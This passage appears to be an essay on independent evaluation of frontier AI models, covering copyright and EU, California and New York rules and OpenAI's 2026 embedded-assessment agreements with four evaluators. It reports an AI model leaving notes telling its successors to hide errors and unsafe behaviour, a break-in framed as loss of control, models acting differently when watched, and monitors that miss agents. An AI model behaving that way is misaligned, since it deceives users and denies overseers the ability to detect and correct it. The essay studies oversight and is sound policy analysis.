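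American copyright law has no specific exemption for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful output. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to bypass a technical lock on copyrighted material, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. Researchers asked for an exemption for AI testing in the 2024 round, and Justice Department officials supported the idea. The Copyright Office advised against it, and the Librarian refused it that October. The office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own services, which an exemption wouldn't change. The next decision is due in 2027.

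The office had a point, because Southen's problem was that Midjourney could shut him out, and a court would probably not have made the company take him back. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the computer crime law. An uninvited tester is therefore unlikely to go to prison. She is much more likely to lose her account halfway through a study, which makes it hard for anyone to check her figures.

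### What the law requires

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that sign agree to have independent external evaluators test any model that could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. They may skip this if the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator.

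Signatories also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can also read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) where one is available. The company may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure policy. It also may not normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days. These terms come close to what the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted, but they cover only people the company accepts. The company writes the criteria for applicants and decides how many evaluators are adequate.

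The Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model through the company's service or ask for the source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies send the detailed safety reports they write under the code to the Commission's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary with sensitive passages removed.

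Another European law, the Digital Services Act, lets researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from social networks and other platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Its rules for these "vetted researchers" have been in operation since October 2025. A researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that she can keep the data safe, and promise to publish her results free of charge. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data or that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose another way to answer her question, and the regulator decides.

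A sociologist studying how a social network spreads rumours has a legal route to its records, but a computer scientist studying whether an AI company's training rewarded deception has no equivalent unless the AI product is part of such a platform.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, mostly requires companies to publish information. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators complies by saying so. Companies must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and give the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

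Two other provisions affect readers of system cards. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, so state investigators can check it later, though ordinary readers can't.

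New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Neither state requires companies to give outside evaluators access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one process that covers both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under Europe's. The company applies it to released models and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, where the danger is that a model gets around the company's oversight.

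States can also obtain records by suing. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, it could bring out records that no invited evaluator has seen, as New York's suit over paroxetine did. But a state usually sues only after something has gone wrong.

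### The invited guests

METR has tested closed models before their release since early 2023, when it was part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. For GPT-4, it had access only to an early version, which it could not train further, and it did not get to test the final one. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks each as a partnership or as done without company involvement. Every assessment of an OpenAI or Anthropic model is a partnership. The three marked "no company involvement" are all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download.

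METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, which METR said was not true of its other reports. METR takes no payment for these assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. The lack of payment removes one obvious conflict of interest, but another remains because a company may not invite back an evaluator that offends it.

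OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for claims about the company's models' abilities and safeguards. This gives outsiders the job of supporting the company's claims. Popper would have wanted them to try to refute those claims, and good evaluators do try, but an arrangement built around the company's claims gives them little room to raise something the company hasn't mentioned.

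Government testers have also depended on companies for access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and found a problem. OpenAI said it had fixed it, but the institute could not properly run the tests needed to confirm that the final version worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI released the model and cited its own external testing campaigns, so readers had to rely on the company's word that the safeguards now worked.

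METR got more access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their chains of thought and examine unpublished evidence about how well the companies could control their own AI agents. According to METR's description of the terms, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and decided which of its unpublished evidence could appear in the public one, but none had editorial control. Covering all four companies in one report also made it harder for any of them to present the result as an endorsement.

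### The promise of employee-like access

The Hugging Face break-in made testing just before release look inadequate. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the London-based evaluator Apollo Research argued that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught it, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo also pointed out that some of the worst risks come from models a company uses internally, long before customers see them, and that safety depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Questioning the model would not reveal, for example, that a monitor covers only half of the company's agents. Apollo asked for evaluators to have the same access as employees.

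On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for a period with access to its internal material. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day and spoke of "employee-like access".

On 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to work on and seven principles for how they should do it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. A week later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

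The accord is a much weaker commitment than Altman's pledge, since an auditor can check a company's controls without anything like an employee's access. When OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, it linked them to the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi noticed that the announcement did not mention the pledge. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating to the weaker commitment, though he hoped he was wrong.

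### Four agreements at OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Evaluator | Question | Material | What it may publish |
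|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Do models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential evidence |
| METR | What misbehaviour did tests and monitors miss in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Samples of checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, according to OpenAI |
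| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own tests of finished models good enough? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks from early December. OpenAI's descriptions of the other two projects give no length.

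Apollo Research will investigate the broadest question, whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI has already found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo will assess whether training encouraged such behaviour, whether determined testing can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

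METR has the most freedom within its limits. It can decide what to look for in the chosen training run, search the records as it likes, and revise its experiments as it learns more. But OpenAI chose the run, and says in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour. A second METR project, on whether OpenAI's monitoring works, awaited agreement on its scope.

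Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI uses to decide whether its models are honest. A company that relies on such tests needs them to be good, and few outsiders have ever seen them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the limits of the arrangement, describing Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce would also learn how test results affect the decision to release a model.

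Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. This could well make the models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to an independent check.

### What the evaluators may say

Apollo and Transluce can't publish everything they learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

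Apollo is more restricted in publishing what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement called an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

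This rule has a fair justification. Employees misremember things and sometimes speak loosely, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. The rule also protects engineers from having such remarks turned into public accusations. Its weakness is that the company decides what it attests to, and only employees may be able to supply the evidence that outsiders most need.

The right to report a refusal makes up for part of this, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one in five statements Apollo wants confirmed is damaging to OpenAI, and that OpenAI refuses to confirm half of the damaging ones and a tenth of the harmless ones, the latter for ordinary reasons of confidentiality. Refused damaging statements then make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the total, and refused harmless ones 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The chance that a refused statement was damaging is

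0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08) ≈ 56%.

A reader who hears of a refusal can raise her estimate from 20% to 56%. If the report doesn't mention the refusal, she has no reason to change her estimate and may even be reassured. A company that knows its refusals will become public also has more reason to confirm awkward facts. This assumes that readers interpret refusals sensibly. A company that protected its secrets strictly and consistently would refuse many harmless statements too, so each refusal would mean less.

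Evaluators had fewer rights only months earlier. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary of a pilot at OpenAI in July and August. Under the agreement, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can see the report in advance and ask for the removal of intellectual property and other unpublished information. Transluce can say publicly if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. It has also promised to list the extra access it asked for and what OpenAI granted or refused. The full text will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redaction. The committee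 is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of the organisation that controls the company, and the public won't see the full text.

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its terms bar it from publishing any results about such models. Ordinary redaction has no equivalent to this ban. If Transluce found that an unreleased model lied in half the tests, the finding would reach the committee but not the public.

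### "Whitelisted coworkers"

Many AI researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the evaluators' access was very narrow. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, she said, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with "whitelisted coworkers".

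Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's team may question, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone OpenAI hasn't selected approaches the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues for wider contact because staff point out things evaluators have overlooked, and evaluators can't suggest people they don't know have relevant information. A worried engineer who wasn't selected is also unlikely to come forward if the company must join the conversation.

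Companies have good reasons to keep many internal discussions private. Slack messages contain personal matters, legal advice and product plans, and an outsider who read them all would learn far more than a safety question requires. This is an argument against unlimited access to Slack, but a weaker one against letting an evaluator search the channels where staff discuss a particular training run, or having a neutral person search them for her.

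In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had a say in much of what the evaluators would investigate, approved members of some teams, and set different terms for each. It also objected to calling the assessments "collaborations". The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it describes match the ones Apollo and Transluce published. Different terms aren't bad in themselves, since the questions differ, but they make the four results hard to compare, and an evaluator negotiating alone can't easily insist on terms that another was refused.

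The commercial ties vary. METR accepts no payment, and Transluce takes only computing, devices and desk space for this project. Apollo has published joint research with OpenAI, including the finding that models behave differently when they know they are being watched. That research suggests Apollo can work closely with the company and still report unwelcome results. Goodfire is less well placed to criticise OpenAI, because OpenAI might still want to buy it. thezvi cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thought Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting the help.

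Critics also connected the agreements with OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated ground was that they had improperly shared information in some way during an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the dismissals were justified. A company is entitled to dismiss people who break its confidentiality rules, but from outside, this would look the same as dismissing them for helping an evaluator too much. Either way, the remaining staff may become more careful about what they tell Apollo.

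The three former employees consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise, and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have an obvious grievance against the company, but they know better than most outsiders what access employees have.

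OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that they can follow a procedure to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that the evaluators had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) lists what Apollo may see, including training code and data, records of some training processes and intermediate versions of models, which is far more than an evaluator with an ordinary account gets. thezvi shared the disappointment about the broken promise, but still called the four organisations good choices and was happy that OpenAI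 was allowing the work without being forced to.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because "employee-like" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI could say that most of its own staff can't see everything either. In October, METR had offered a more useful definition, in which evaluators running their own experiments should ideally have the access to code and computing systems that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". By that standard, OpenAI should compare Apollo's team with its own researchers who study deceptive models, who can presumably message a colleague without asking permission.

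### Apollo and OpenAI disagree about the scope

The dispute became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had committed to. He said the company had interpreted the entire scope of the evaluation as "part of a model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during talks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that, according to Chen, evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and Apollo could ask for more.

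The two statements don't directly contradict each other, since a team could have everything connected with the largest reinforcement learning run and still have only part of one model's training. Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI didn't say which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

The material's value depends on how well it fits Apollo's four questions. Records of one large run could largely show whether that run rewarded subversion. They reveal little about earlier and later stages of training, and nothing about internal use, for which Apollo would need the company's logs. Experts consulted by the news site TechCrunch thought the limits would prevent Apollo from judging credibly whether the models follow their makers' intentions. Nightingale's researchers predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion,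 as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also noted.

Such a report would still have some value if it stated plainly which evidence was missing. It would also put some pressure on OpenAI, which has said publicly that Apollo will examine these four claims. Chen's complaint about pressure during negotiations is understandable, but public pressure is nearly the only kind an unpaid or invited evaluator can apply. The evaluator can't fine the company or delay a release, and walking away would leave the public with less information than before.

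### Choosing the question and publishing the answer

Scientists who doubt a published result choose their own questions. The Copenhagen physicists who suspected a problem with LIGO's noise needed nobody's approval to investigate it. OpenAI and each evaluator agree on the question in advance, so the company can keep a question out of the evaluation. thezvi noticed that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR came closest to choosing its own question, but OpenAI picked the training run.

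Who chooses the evaluators matters nearly as much. Harvard let an outside institute's panel choose who would check its air pollution data. OpenAI picked its four evaluators itself and must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff. Screening people for security before giving them access to unreleased models is reasonable, and no outside body can yet do it for every company. But OpenAI also screens for conflicts of interest, and a company may see a conflict in a researcher whom others would call a critic. Under Merton's norm of universalism, people should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, and a company can quietly avoid that norm by excluding a critic before she has made any claim.

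Like Boyle's witnesses, six Apollo staff will examine material that no other scientist can inspect. Unlike in an open science, other scientists can't repeat their analysis or catch their mistakes. Apollo's disclosure of its methods and limits serves the same purpose as Boyle's detailed reports, and Transluce has agreed to describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These disclosures help readers decide how much to trust a conclusion, but don't let them test it. OpenAI could easily improve on this by letting a second evaluator re-examine a sample of the same records.

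The agreements have better publication terms than the ones they replaced. They let an evaluator warn readers that something is missing and say how much it matters, which no one could do under the terms of the summer pilot. But Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise from models a company is using only internally, and Transluce may test those models but may not write about them.
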